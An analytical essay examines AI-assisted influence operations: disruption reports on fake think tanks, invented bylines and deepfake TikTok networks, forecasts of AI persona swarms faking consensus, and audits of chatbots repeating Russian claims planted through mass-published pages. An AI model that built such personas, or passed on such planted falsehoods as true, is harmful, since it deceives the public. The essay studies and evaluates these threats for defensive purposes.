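In Malaysia, operators faked signs of an audience. A commercial platform linked to a technology company in Istanbul ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a news site called "Malaysia Pulse", which rewrote real reporting under invented bylines. Its dashboard let users choose how many artificial views a post should get, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. Anthropic rated the campaign Category Two because it found no evidence that real communities had taken up the material. Figures from such a dashboard are a poor guide to reach because they count the operation's own accounts as an audience.

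### An institute with borrowed names

The International Burke Institute (IBI), a supposed think tank in Israel, was at the centre of the Russian campaign whose article mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". To appear credible, its website listed real scholars as its experts, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Fortune (2026) contacted another listed author, who hadn't known the site was using her name, and noticed that some of the experts had died before the institute existed. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, adds that the institute listed at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts, none of whom had heard of it.

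OpenAI checked 36 IBI articles and found that 34 were copies of real research by other people. One, on migration, came from the Migration Policy Institute, but IBI attributed it to an Australian professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. Those posts got few views and the official IBI accounts had few subscribers, though the operation's Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three.

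IBI had copied Fukuyama's name without gaining his readers, and flawless promotional posts didn't make up for that. The institute may have been more useful as a credential, since an editor is more likely to reply to a stranger from a think tank with a long list of famous experts than to one with no affiliation. According to Brandt, Meta found that the operators had also tried to place invented papers by fictitious authors on real academic research platforms. OpenAI likewise thought IBI was important because of the assets it had built rather than the audience it had reached.

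Owning a real channel avoids this problem, though the channel may still be small. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media, including the broadcaster RT and Sputnik's Moldovan, African and Spanish-language services. These outlets already had an audience, but the published material that Anthropic matched to the accounts ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast. Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic that the Wagner Group created and funded, combined an existing audience with hidden ownership. Its listeners could mistake it for an ordinary local station, whereas Sputnik is openly Russian. Hidden ownership on that scale takes money and years of local work, and AI does little to reduce either.

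### Dr Godsin finds a publisher

Two further cases in OpenAI's February report involved both fake pages and real news sites, so the same operators tried both routes.

The first, called Trolling Stone, defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its operators set up six Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets, and generated comments attacking the local edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had reported on the case. Instructions to the team required each fake account to post 20 times a day. The pages typically had a few hundred followers and got fewer than ten reactions per post. But regional news outlets in Argentina published some of the operation's articles, and OpenAI could not establish how they had come to accept them. Some of the comments against *Rolling Stone* then linked to an article on several news sites, which made otherwise ordinary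 trolling appear to cite the press. One of the operators had edited that article with ChatGPT the day before publication.

The second, No Bell, produced articles for African readers that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in the university's library or in Norway's national research database. A photograph published as Godsin's also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The operation's most popular Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. Nonetheless, 53 articles under Godsin's name were online, including one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*.

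Both operations reached the low end of Category Four because real news sites published articles they had planted. Those sites had their own readers, while the pages the operators built themselves had almost no audience. Nobody has published figures for how many people read the planted articles, so some may have had fewer readers than a popular Facebook post.

### Bogus Bylines

The best-documented case of using AI to plant articles became public on 8 October 2026, in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. OpenAI had banned a group of accounts that appeared to be in Iran and mostly wrote prompts in Persian. The users polished long English articles about the conflict between the US and Iran, drafted emails offering them to editors, and wrote internal reports. They posed as seven invented journalists from Western countries. The operation looked like the work of a firm with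 a paying client, but OpenAI could not identify the firm.

OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. The first appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the articles became more frequent after the war began. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the outlets as small and medium-sized and mostly focused on international affairs or the Middle East, though one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

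One of the invented journalists was Ervin B. Hoskins, "an American freelance writer" with accounts on X and Instagram. X's public account information showed that he connected through an Android app in West Asia, and Instagram's showed that his account was based in Iran. ChatGPT could give Hoskins fluent American English, but a quick check of either profile would have given an editor good reason to question his identity.

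NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) names two of the outlets: the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, and Middle East Monitor, based in Britain. NBC News counted at least 21 articles in Middle East Monitor by four of the invented authors. That is about a fifth of all the articles OpenAI found. Middle East Monitor has since taken down the authors' pages.

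The same operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two. This resembles the Fish Food comparison, since the operators, the model and the war were the same but the route to readers was different. However, a 1,500-word article and a one-line comment differ in more than where they appear, and the ratings depend on media pickup.

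### Did better English open the door?

Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, thinks AI did more than save the Iranian operators time. He told NPR that it helped them write text that seemed authentic enough for "legitimate outlets" to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago.

If Linvill is right, the operators gained the channel through realism. The case is like that of "Anna" and the *Port Ellery Gazette*, but with real newspapers. Suppose an operator sends 500 articles to editors. If the editors accept 2 per cent of articles in clumsy English and 20 per cent of those in fluent English, fluency raises the number published from 10 to 100. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI cuts only the cheap part of the work would then be wrong for planted articles. A published article also makes the next pitch easier,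 because the invented journalist now has published work to show.

The acceptance rates are unknown. OpenAI counted the articles that outlets published, but there is no count of those that editors rejected, or of how similar pitches fared before the operators had AI. Some of the known placements also don't support Linvill's explanation. Anyone can open an account in the community section of Daily Kos, and staff don't review posts before publication, so the operators had no editor to convince. The site's rules forbid impersonation, but the posts were still up when NPR reported on them.

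Outlets also publish poor text. The No Bell operators sometimes tried to hide their use of AI by removing the long dashes that ChatGPT tends to produce. This garbled a sentence in one article, but a news site in Ghana still published it. Influence operations were planting articles before language models existed, as the "Alice Donovan" articles show. Some outlets apparently publish almost anything that is free, on topic and in line with their views.

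Fluency probably matters more at outlets where someone reads the submissions. The most useful evidence is from Middle East Monitor, which published 21 articles by four invented writers over a period of months, but nobody has said how its editors chose articles. The operators needed only competent English, a plausible biography and an article of the right length, which a good human translator could also have supplied at a higher price. They did not need deepfakes, and once the text was good enough for an editor to accept, polishing it further would have gained them little.

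Because AI can write fluently, operators also don't need freelancers like those who exposed the Internet Research Agency's publications. The Iranian operators could invent seven foreign correspondents without hiring anyone who might become suspicious.

### Dark Clark

The other operation in OpenAI's October report hired real people instead. It is the only operation that OpenAI has put in Category Five. Its operators worked from Russia and targeted several Latin American countries, including Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there, though some of their work seemed designed to influence local politics.

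The operators ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. They controlled it through an invented manager, "Mia Clark", after whom OpenAI named the operation Dark Clark. According to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, Clark hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work. OpenAI believes these employees did not know they were working for Russians. The center published more than 60 articles, much of the material being original research that the staff did in good faith. OpenAI called the center the most complex front it had disrupted.

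The operation's biggest success began with an email that the operators claimed to have sent to schools in Lima in May 2026, from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine and to mention Stepan Bandera, who led a movement for Ukrainian independence in the 1930s and 1940s. Some Ukrainian nationalists still admire Bandera, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators reported that some schools had complied and sent back photographs.

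The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported that one such event had taken place. A Polish outlet then covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting a ban on entry for people who professed support for Bandera. The material had reached the politician within about two months. OpenAI based its Category Five rating on the politician's response.

The operators only had to forge one official email well enough to convince a few head teachers, who were used to following instructions from that authority. The school event that followed was genuine, and so were the photographs and the news reports that it had happened, but readers didn't know who had asked for it. A fabricated video of Peruvian children praising Bandera would have been easier to disprove.

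AI played only a small part. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign material. They did generate fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. But human researchers produced much of the output of the operation with the highest rating. That operation is therefore only weak evidence that AI helps a message travel, though it is good evidence that false identities and real outlets can carry one a long way.

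Much of the story also relies on claims by operators who were trying to impress their bosses. OpenAI warns that they claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their claims of success "cannot be taken at face value". The press reports and the politician's response are public and can be checked, but the claims that the operators sent the email and that several schools obeyed it come from their internal reports. The operators also claimed credit for work that others have linked to Politology, a network that grew out of the Wagner Group's political operations. This work included an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was behind Dark Clark. Linvill thought the operators had used AI as a shortcut, and that it had helped to get them caught.

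### What the ratings measure

Arranged by category, the operations form a tidy pattern.

| Operation | Route to an audience | Main use of AI | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | Fake accounts | Posts and cartoons | One |
| Malaysian platform | Fake accounts and a fake news site | Building software, rewriting news | Two |
| Bogus Bylines: comments | Fake accounts | Short comments | Two |
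| IBI | Fake institute, its social accounts and Telegram channels | Promotional posts | Low Three |
| Fish Food | Rybar's own channels and popular X accounts | Posts in several languages | High Three |
| Trolling Stone | Fake Facebook pages, then regional news sites | Articles and comments | Low Four |
| No Bell | Fake Facebook pages, then African news sites | Long articles | Low Four |
| Bogus Bylines: articles | About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets | Polishing articles, pitching to editors | Four |
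| Dark Clark | Forged official email, front institute, foreign press | Internal reports | Five |

OpenAI draws the same conclusion from the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Operations that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. That may well be true, but the categories can't prove it, because media pickup puts an operation in Category Four. An operation that uses only fake accounts can't be placed in that category, however many people it reaches, and the table would look much the same if nobody had read the planted articles.

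The order of the categories can be misleading. Fish Food's most popular tweet had over 150,000 views, but the operation stayed in Category Three because no mainstream outlet repeated it. Dr Godsin's article in Ghana helped to put No Bell in Category Four, even if only 500 people read it. Ranking the two operations by number of readers might well reverse their order. "Mainstream" also overstates the standing of some of the outlets that published planted articles, since a post in an open community section is closer to a blog than to a newspaper report.

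Ratings can also be based on mistakes. OpenAI had put Stop News, a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, in Category Three partly because its site claimed partnerships with media organisations. OpenAI later found that these partnerships were probably fictional, so the operators had probably raised their rating by claiming channels they did not have.

The change over time is no better evidence that AI has made operations stronger. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first such report, in May 2024, rated higher than Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Dark Clark reached Category Five in 2026, but mainly with methods similar to those the Soviet Union used. OpenAI wrote that its two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

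A fair comparison would count readers in the same way for every route. The Fish Food tweets come closest, because X supplied the view counts for all of them. For planted articles, outlets would have to publish traffic figures, which they have little reason to do just after learning they printed propaganda. Follower counts are a poor substitute, as Focus Lens News showed. An outlet with 2 million Facebook followers may show any one article to only a small fraction of them.

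### Who is keeping the record

Nearly all of these cases come from two companies that sell the technology involved. Each can see activity on its own service but has to search for the rest. The articles on IBI's website didn't come from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could not explain what role a few real people in Israel had played in the institute. Anthropic could not determine how much of the Russian state outlets' output had passed through Claude. The Chinese police user worked for an organisation that also ran Chinese models on its own computers, where no American company can see the prompts. Operators who know how to run their own models may be more skilled than those who describe their plans to ChatGPT, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless operators.

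The companies also have interests in how people read these cases. OpenAI sells AI-written content, so it has an interest in concluding that such content was not the decisive factor in Fish Food. It also needs data centres, which gives it an interest in reporting on Chinese posts against American ones, though it rated that campaign a failure. Both companies benefit from appearing vigilant. These interests don't make the findings false, and outsiders have confirmed some of them. NPR and NBC News found the invented authors' articles, and Fortune contacted scholars on IBI's list. Brandt, who used to direct the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, argues that AI companies should report regularly because they can see activity that governments and social media platforms may miss.

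Independent researchers Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reached similar conclusions about quality in *Cheap Tricks*, which examined nine operations, including Russian and Chinese ones. They found that operators routinely used AI, but much of the output was poor, including unconvincing synthetic newsreaders, clumsy translations, and fake news sites with pieces of the prompt left in their headlines. Little of it attracted attention from real people.

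This material may have failed because it was bad, in which case better models would help. Or it may have failed because it came from accounts and sites that nobody followed, and the operators had no reason to improve it. The Fish Food tweets favour the second explanation, because text from a single prompt did very well on one account and very badly on another. But tweets are easy to write well, so the comparison may not apply to a synthetic newsreader that viewers laugh at.

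### Storm-1516 and the yachts

Storm-1516 is a Russian operation that researchers have followed mainly without the help of AI companies. Microsoft named it, and Linvill and Patrick Warren at Clemson described its methods in late 2023, comparing them to money laundering. The operators first place a story somewhere obscure, often in a video by a supposed whistleblower on a new YouTube channel. They then pass it through several outlets, some invented and some real sites that take paid articles, until its origin is hard to see. Finally, people with large followings pick it up, many probably unaware of its origin.

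One story claimed that associates of President Zelensky had bought two luxury yachts for $75 million, implying that they had used American aid. It spread through DC Weekly, a site that posed as a Washington newspaper and used AI to rewrite other outlets' articles. The yachts were still for sale, but members of Congress repeated the claim or mentioned yachts while debating further aid to Ukraine, which would put the story in Category Five.

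DC Weekly used AI to fill the rest of the site. A false story about yachts looks more credible among dozens of ordinary news articles than alone on an empty page, and AI made those articles almost free. A study of individual fakes would miss this form of realism, because the AI-written articles could all be accurate. They made the site look like a newspaper, but influencers and politicians brought in the readers by sharing the story.

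The operation used the same method against Kamala Harris in September 2024. In a video, a woman claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run in 2011, and the story first appeared on the website of a made-up San Francisco television station. The Russia-linked video about James Talarico made a similar accusation in the 2026 midterms, but probably used AI instead of an actor. Replacing the actor makes such videos cheaper and leaves nobody who might later confess, but someone with an audience still has to share them.

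The yacht story travelled unusually far, but its reach is weak evidence of its effect. Clemson researchers later tested DC Weekly's articles on readers, which hardly anyone has done for a real operation, but an experiment can't recreate a debate in Congress. Many of the politicians who mentioned yachts already opposed the aid for other reasons. Congress approved the aid in April 2024 after months of delay, and nobody can tell whether the delay would have been shorter without the story.

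## Whether AI content can win an audience without a borrowed channel

Most fake-account networks that use AI have drawn few real readers, but one that targeted Canadians in late 2026 did much better. *Stolen Faces* (2026), by Steel and seven co-authors at McGill University, describes at least 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram, that posted deepfakes of real influencers. Between 7 August and 4 November, the accounts published 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million plays, or about 6,900 each. If those plays came from real people, operators may be able to use AI to reach an audience as well as to make content, and might not need the *Gazette*'s page.

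### Millions of plays, few followers

The McGill researchers found the accounts by tracing the same formats, titles, captions and typing errors across them. They compared some of the videos with the original footage to show how the operators worked. In June 2026, Ashley Hetherington, an American creator, posted a TikTok video about dating as a Christian woman. In October, an Instagram account called Raven used the first 21 seconds, with an AI voice and redrawn lips, to make Hetherington appear to discuss tariffs, Canadian job losses and Alberta's referendum. Raven looped the clip forwards and backwards for 200 seconds. On a scale where 1 means identical, the pixel values correlate closely with the original for the hair (0.90) and eyes (0.84), but less closely for the mouth (0.61).

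At the start, only three accounts were posting, with two videos a day between them. By early November, 157 accounts were posting 108 a day. Videos about the trade war between Canada and the United States drew 71 per cent of the views.

The network had too few followers to explain these numbers. Steel and co-authors report that most of its TikTok followers were registered in Canada (16,055) or the United States (14,467), so it had at most about 61,000 followers on TikTok. TikTok accounted for 82 per cent of the plays, or roughly 18 million. The average account posted 11 videos. If the accounts had similar numbers of followers, and every follower watched every video once, followers would have accounted for less than 4 per cent of the TikTok plays. The rest came from people who didn't follow the accounts, most of whom probably saw the videos because TikTok recommended them.

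### How a feed tests a new video

A new account has no followers, so a feed built from the accounts each user follows gives it no audience. TikTok's main feed instead relies heavily on predictions of what each user will watch. Roughly, this kind of feed shows a new video to a small group of people and, if they finish, replay or share it, shows it to a larger group.

Suppose the first batch is 300 people, each later batch is ten times larger than the one before, and one video in five passes each test. Four-fifths of the videos stop at 300 plays, while one in 125 reaches the fourth batch and collects about 333,000. The average is 4,500 plays, and the videos that reach the fourth batch supply 59 per cent of the total. An operator facing such odds needs more videos more than a better one, and AI makes extra videos almost free. Without AI, at $300 each, the 3,201 Canadian videos would have cost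 about $960,000.

The network's average of 6,900 plays could likewise come from thousands of moderately popular videos, or from 22 with a million plays each and almost none for the rest. Its most popular story, a fabricated "48-hour ultimatum" from President Trump, got 5.1 million views, nearly a quarter of the total. This suggests that plays were spread unevenly, though several videos may have told that story.

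Accounts that aim for profit have reached much larger audiences. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* examines 383 automated TikTok accounts that post AI-made material, including sexualised images, racist stereotypes and plausible news of events that never happened. They collected over 4.5 billion views, about 12 million per account, compared with 75,000 per account in the Canadian network. Some of them may have been running for much longer, so the comparison is rough. Still, AI-made videos can reach a huge audience without a borrowed channel, at least when they are designed purely to hold attention.

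Another comparison favours established creators. NPR found TikTok accounts that copied real creators' words, including the pauses and "ums", and had an invented face and voice deliver them. According to ISPR's *AI deepfake MCs are fooling millions on TikTok with fake news* (2026), an original conspiracy video about incinerators at a detention facility had nearly 20 million views, while its AI copy had 200,000. The script was the same, so the gap must come from the presenter, the account, luck or the timing, since many people had already seen the original when the copy appeared. Even so, the copy got more views than the most-viewed of Rybar's tweets, which came from an account with over 600,000 followers.

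A platform's recommendation feed isn't enough to win an audience. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi also posted on YouTube, and none of its videos there had more than four views.

### Realism or impersonation?

The stolen faces could help in different ways, depending on whether viewers recognise them. Few people watching a video about tariffs would know Hetherington, and the account used the name Raven. Her face made the video more realistic by giving the script a believable human presenter. It may also have increased the video's reach, because feeds show a video to more people when viewers keep watching it.

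Cole Bennett's case is different because it involves impersonation as well as realism. Bennett comments on Albertan politics and has hundreds of thousands of followers. In October 2026, he found deepfakes that put an AI voice over his own videos. A viewer who recognises him might trust the message for that reason, but recognition also helps to expose the fake. *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers' faces to spread political disinformation* (Serapio, 2026) reports that Bennett learned about the videos because followers sent them to him.

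The operators did not gain access to the influencer's followers in either case. This is the main difference from taking over Bennett's account, which would have put a message in front of people who had chosen to hear from him. An operator could measure how much a stolen face adds by having invented presenters read half the scripts.

### Plays are not persuasion

A play may last only a few seconds, and one person can account for several. Operators can also order artificial plays, as the Malaysian platform's users could. The many followers registered in North America make a real audience more likely here, but they don't prove the plays were real.

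The play counts also don't show that anyone changed their mind. Eady and colleagues found no sign that the Russian posts of 2016 changed people's minds. The Canadian network might have been more persuasive, since a video recommended by a feed can reach people who don't already agree with it, but nobody has surveyed its viewers to find out.

The network's purpose is unclear too. Steel and the co-authors don't know who ran it, but they conclude that the operators were almost certainly outside North America, with some signs pointing to China. One account made six reels from a single clip of the creator Andrei Jikh. In one, Jikh appears to say that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that Canada is building a future beyond the United States. A propagandist with a settled message would be unlikely to post both, but someone testing which script gets more plays might well do so, and could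 later sell the accounts or use them for propaganda. One reason to doubt a commercial motive is that the network had no visible way to make money, unlike the 340 Facebook pages of AI-generated fake news that the McGill centre had found in June.

### Agents that join the community

A recommended video gives an operator a stranger's attention for a minute or so. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, that AI could also build lasting relationships. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they post. The agents adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

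In Port Ellery, a swarm might spend months in the town's Facebook groups. One agent asks about tide tables, another sells an outboard motor and several complain about parking. By the time the agents mention the secret memo, residents think of them as neighbours, and the operators have built a trusted channel without stealing or buying one.

The agents can also create the appearance of agreement. Suppose a resident puts the odds that the memo is real at 1 to 10, and treats each neighbour who vouches for it as independent evidence that multiplies those odds by 1.2. Twenty neighbours multiply the odds by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, which raises the probability from 9 to 79 per cent. If one operator controls all 20, they provide no more evidence than one neighbour would, and the probability should rise only to about 11 per cent. Schroeder and colleagues think swarms would be good at faking agreement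 because varied personas look independent, whereas older bots were detectable because they repeated each other.

Some of the necessary components exist. Language models can write falsehoods that readers rate as more human-like than those written by people, chatbots have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory conversations, and researchers have built groups of agents that remember, plan and communicate. The claim that such groups can win followers in real communities and change opinions there at scale is still a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the routes to harm they describe "conditional claims that may materialize", and say that platform design will influence how much damage swarms do. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), which considers the risk in Mali and Ethiopia, still found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence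 operations at scale.

Part of the forecast assumes the very reach it is supposed to explain. Schroeder and colleagues expect that, given enough feedback, swarms may run millions of small experiments and copy the winning posts. But such experiments need viewers. A common rule of thumb for comparing two success rates near p that differ by d requires about

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

people for each version. To tell a post that 5 per cent of viewers share from one that 6 per cent share, an operator needs about 8,300 viewers for each. A million such tests would take nearly 17 billion views. Larger differences need far fewer viewers, and an agent can learn something from a single angry reply. Still, a network with 6,900 plays per video can learn quickly, while one whose posts nobody sees has almost nothing to learn from.

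Schroeder and colleagues use the Russian campaign of 2016 to illustrate how reliance on human labour limits influence operations, a limit AI could remove. But this limit explains only part of the campaign's weakness, because the Russian posts reached mainly people who already favoured Trump. An AI agent that joined a group of committed supporters would also reach mainly people who already agreed. To reach undecided people, it would have to join their groups and be accepted there.

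They also predict that if AI posts flood social media, users and ranking systems may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would make established channels more valuable, so successful swarms could increase the rewards for hijacking a celebrity's account or placing an article in a newspaper.

### The GoLaxy documents

The closest thing to a real swarm in the public record may be a system from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company closely aligned with the government's interests. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, company documents leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University describe a system that mines social media profiles and creates personas whose messages adapt to particular audiences. GoLaxy allegedly used personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and against opponents of Hong Kong's national security law. It also compiled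 profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders.

GoLaxy denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. If they are genuine, they show that a company was working on several of the capabilities in Schroeder and colleagues' definition, including adaptation and tailored personas. They don't show that the personas worked without close supervision or that real people listened to them. A profile of a politician is evidence of preparation, but it doesn't show that anyone contacted that politician.

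Another reason for caution is that the documents mention DeepSeek's open-source reasoning model, which came out in January 2025, a year after the Taiwanese election. Any personas active in that election must have run on something else, so the newest features don't prove what GoLaxy did in 2024.

### Pages written for machines

Chatbots give an operator another way to reach people without going through an editor or influencer. They already have an audience that asks them questions, and a false claim can get into their answers through training data or live search.

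Developers train models on web pages, so an operator can publish the same claim on hundreds of sites and hope that a future model learns it. The method is slow because the claim has no effect until a developer trains a new model. Developers can also remove duplicates or whole sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded sites under EU sanctions and known sources of disinformation.

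Live search is much faster. When a user asks about a recent event, the chatbot searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds and answers from them. If someone in Port Ellery asks whether a secret memo promises to close the fishing grounds, the operators' pages may be the only ones that mention it. Researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a "data void".

The best-known suspected attempt to exploit chatbots is the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Russian websites that mostly republish other people's material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, thinks the network aims to influence chatbots rather than readers. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Schroeder and colleagues point to its duplicated articles, awkward page design and low human traffic as signs that it targets the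 programs that collect web pages for AI. Those signs are suggestive, but a wasteful propaganda contractor might produce similar sites.

### Five audits with different questions

Researchers have since asked chatbots thousands of questions about Russian claims, with results that seem to contradict each other.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread; Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* gives the detailed results. In tests run from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each one. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that Wagner Group founder Yevgeny Prigozhin created. The Ukrainian site InternetUA summarised the Demos results in July 2026.

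Two more audits appeared in the autumn. The Global Disinformation Index commissioned tests of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), using questions about topics that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies examined which sources four AI assistants cited in answers about Latvia's parliamentary election.

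| Audit | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Ten chatbots, 15 false stories | 34% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it, 18% gave no answer |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 416 from four chatbots | 5% supported a false claim, 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Demos, 2026 | 3,000 from five models | About 17% supported the claims, 52% refuted them |
| GDI | 128 from each of two models | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim |
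| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 from four assistants | Hostile-state sources cited in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |

The choice of questions explains much of the variation in results. The April 2025 study used 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard, three about widely debunked claims, and five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. Each prompt produced 32 answers. Pravda sites appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts, 20 of the 160 about obscure stories, and none of the 96 about widely debunked claims. The researchers also complained that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts and had counted some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

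GDI's high rates need similar care, because they include answers that repeated a claim and then disputed it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 per cent and Mistral in 48 per cent. That is about 20 per cent of all Claude's answers on contested or false claims and 34 per cent of Mistral's, which is still a lot.

The April 2025 study attributed its results to data voids rather than successful manipulation. The two explanations overlap, because anyone who invents an event also creates a data void and can fill it before journalists know there is a claim to deny. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It had not, so mainstream outlets had no capture to report. Some of Mistral's eight answers reported no evidence for the claim, and others stated it as fact.

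The Latvian results are harder to reconcile with either explanation. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a lack of other material can't be the main reason. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of the hostile citations. Openly Russian state media and institutions supplied most of them, and the proportion didn't rise as the election approached. Similarly, 20.9 per cent of Russian-language answers about Sweden's 2026 election cited such sources. Apparently the assistants treated established Russian outlets as normal sources for Russian speakers. Owning a well-known outlet was therefore far more useful to an operator than publishing millions of pages on unknown ones, much as the channel view would predict.

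An answer can cite a hostile source without repeating a falsehood, and the answers in the Latvian study were generally factual. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and spread fewer of them uncritically than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and they may matter more because people see them without choosing to consult a chatbot.

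AI tools repeat some false claims soon after they appear. Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated falsehoods from the Russia-linked video about James Talarico before election day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Blocking the original sites may not help once a claim has spread. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but Claude agreed with the claim in a similar number of answers either way (10 and 13 of 34).

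None of these audits measures how often real users get such answers. ChatGPT alone had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026). If each user asked one question a week, and one question in 100,000 fell into a void that Russian sites had filled, there would be 9,000 such questions a week. At the rates GDI found for Claude and Mistral, between 1,800 and 3,100 of the answers would present a false claim as true. The true frequency could be a hundred times higher or lower, and only the AI companies have the data to calculate it.

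### What would show that the limit has gone

Kapoor and Narayanan argued that distribution costs far more than production, and the most direct test of that claim is the price of a real viewer. If each video in the Canadian network cost a dollar to make and post, and all the plays were genuine, the operators paid about 14 cents per thousand plays. Advertisers usually pay several dollars per thousand views. Distribution on that kind of feed would then be nearly free, and the claim would be wrong there.

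One successful network could still be a fluke. Researchers could open new accounts and post harmless videos, some with human presenters and some with AI ones, then compare both median and average views. If most AI-run accounts found a substantial audience within weeks, without advertising or help from popular users, operators would have little reason to use someone else's channel. If only one account in a hundred did, the advantage would come from being able to run a hundred accounts, and platforms could reduce it by making accounts harder to open.

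Removing the Canadian network's accounts would also test whether the operators could keep their audience. All the accounts were still active on 11 November, so the network's growth shows what the operators could do when TikTok and Instagram did not intervene. If replacement accounts regained the same reach within days, the platforms could no longer take the audience away. For swarms, the equivalent evidence would be platform records showing that residents of a real community had followed, answered and defended AI personas over several months.

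To test chatbots, researchers could invent harmless claims, publish some on five new pages and others on 5,000, and ask the chatbots the same questions every week. Answers to obscure questions would probably change, because the chatbots would have few other sources. If answers also changed on subjects that reliable outlets cover well, and changed more as the number of pages grew, mass publication would be enough to reach a chatbot's whole audience.

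## What experiments show about realism, source and persuasion

Survey experiments can show whether people changed their minds, unlike play counts and chatbot audits, because researchers decide at random who sees what. If one group watches a video, another reads a transcript and a third sees neither, any difference between the groups' average answers comes from the message or from chance. In terms of E = N × a × d, the researchers fix the audience (N) and measure acceptance (a) and the change in those who accept (d), often as a single figure. The case for channels depends on a and d varying much less than N.

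### Telling AI media from real media

People are still slightly better than guessing at telling AI-generated video from human-made video. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5 per cent correctly. On average they predicted their own scores well but ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high compared with others. Those who were too sure about individual clips were also more willing to share them and more inclined to think them human-made.

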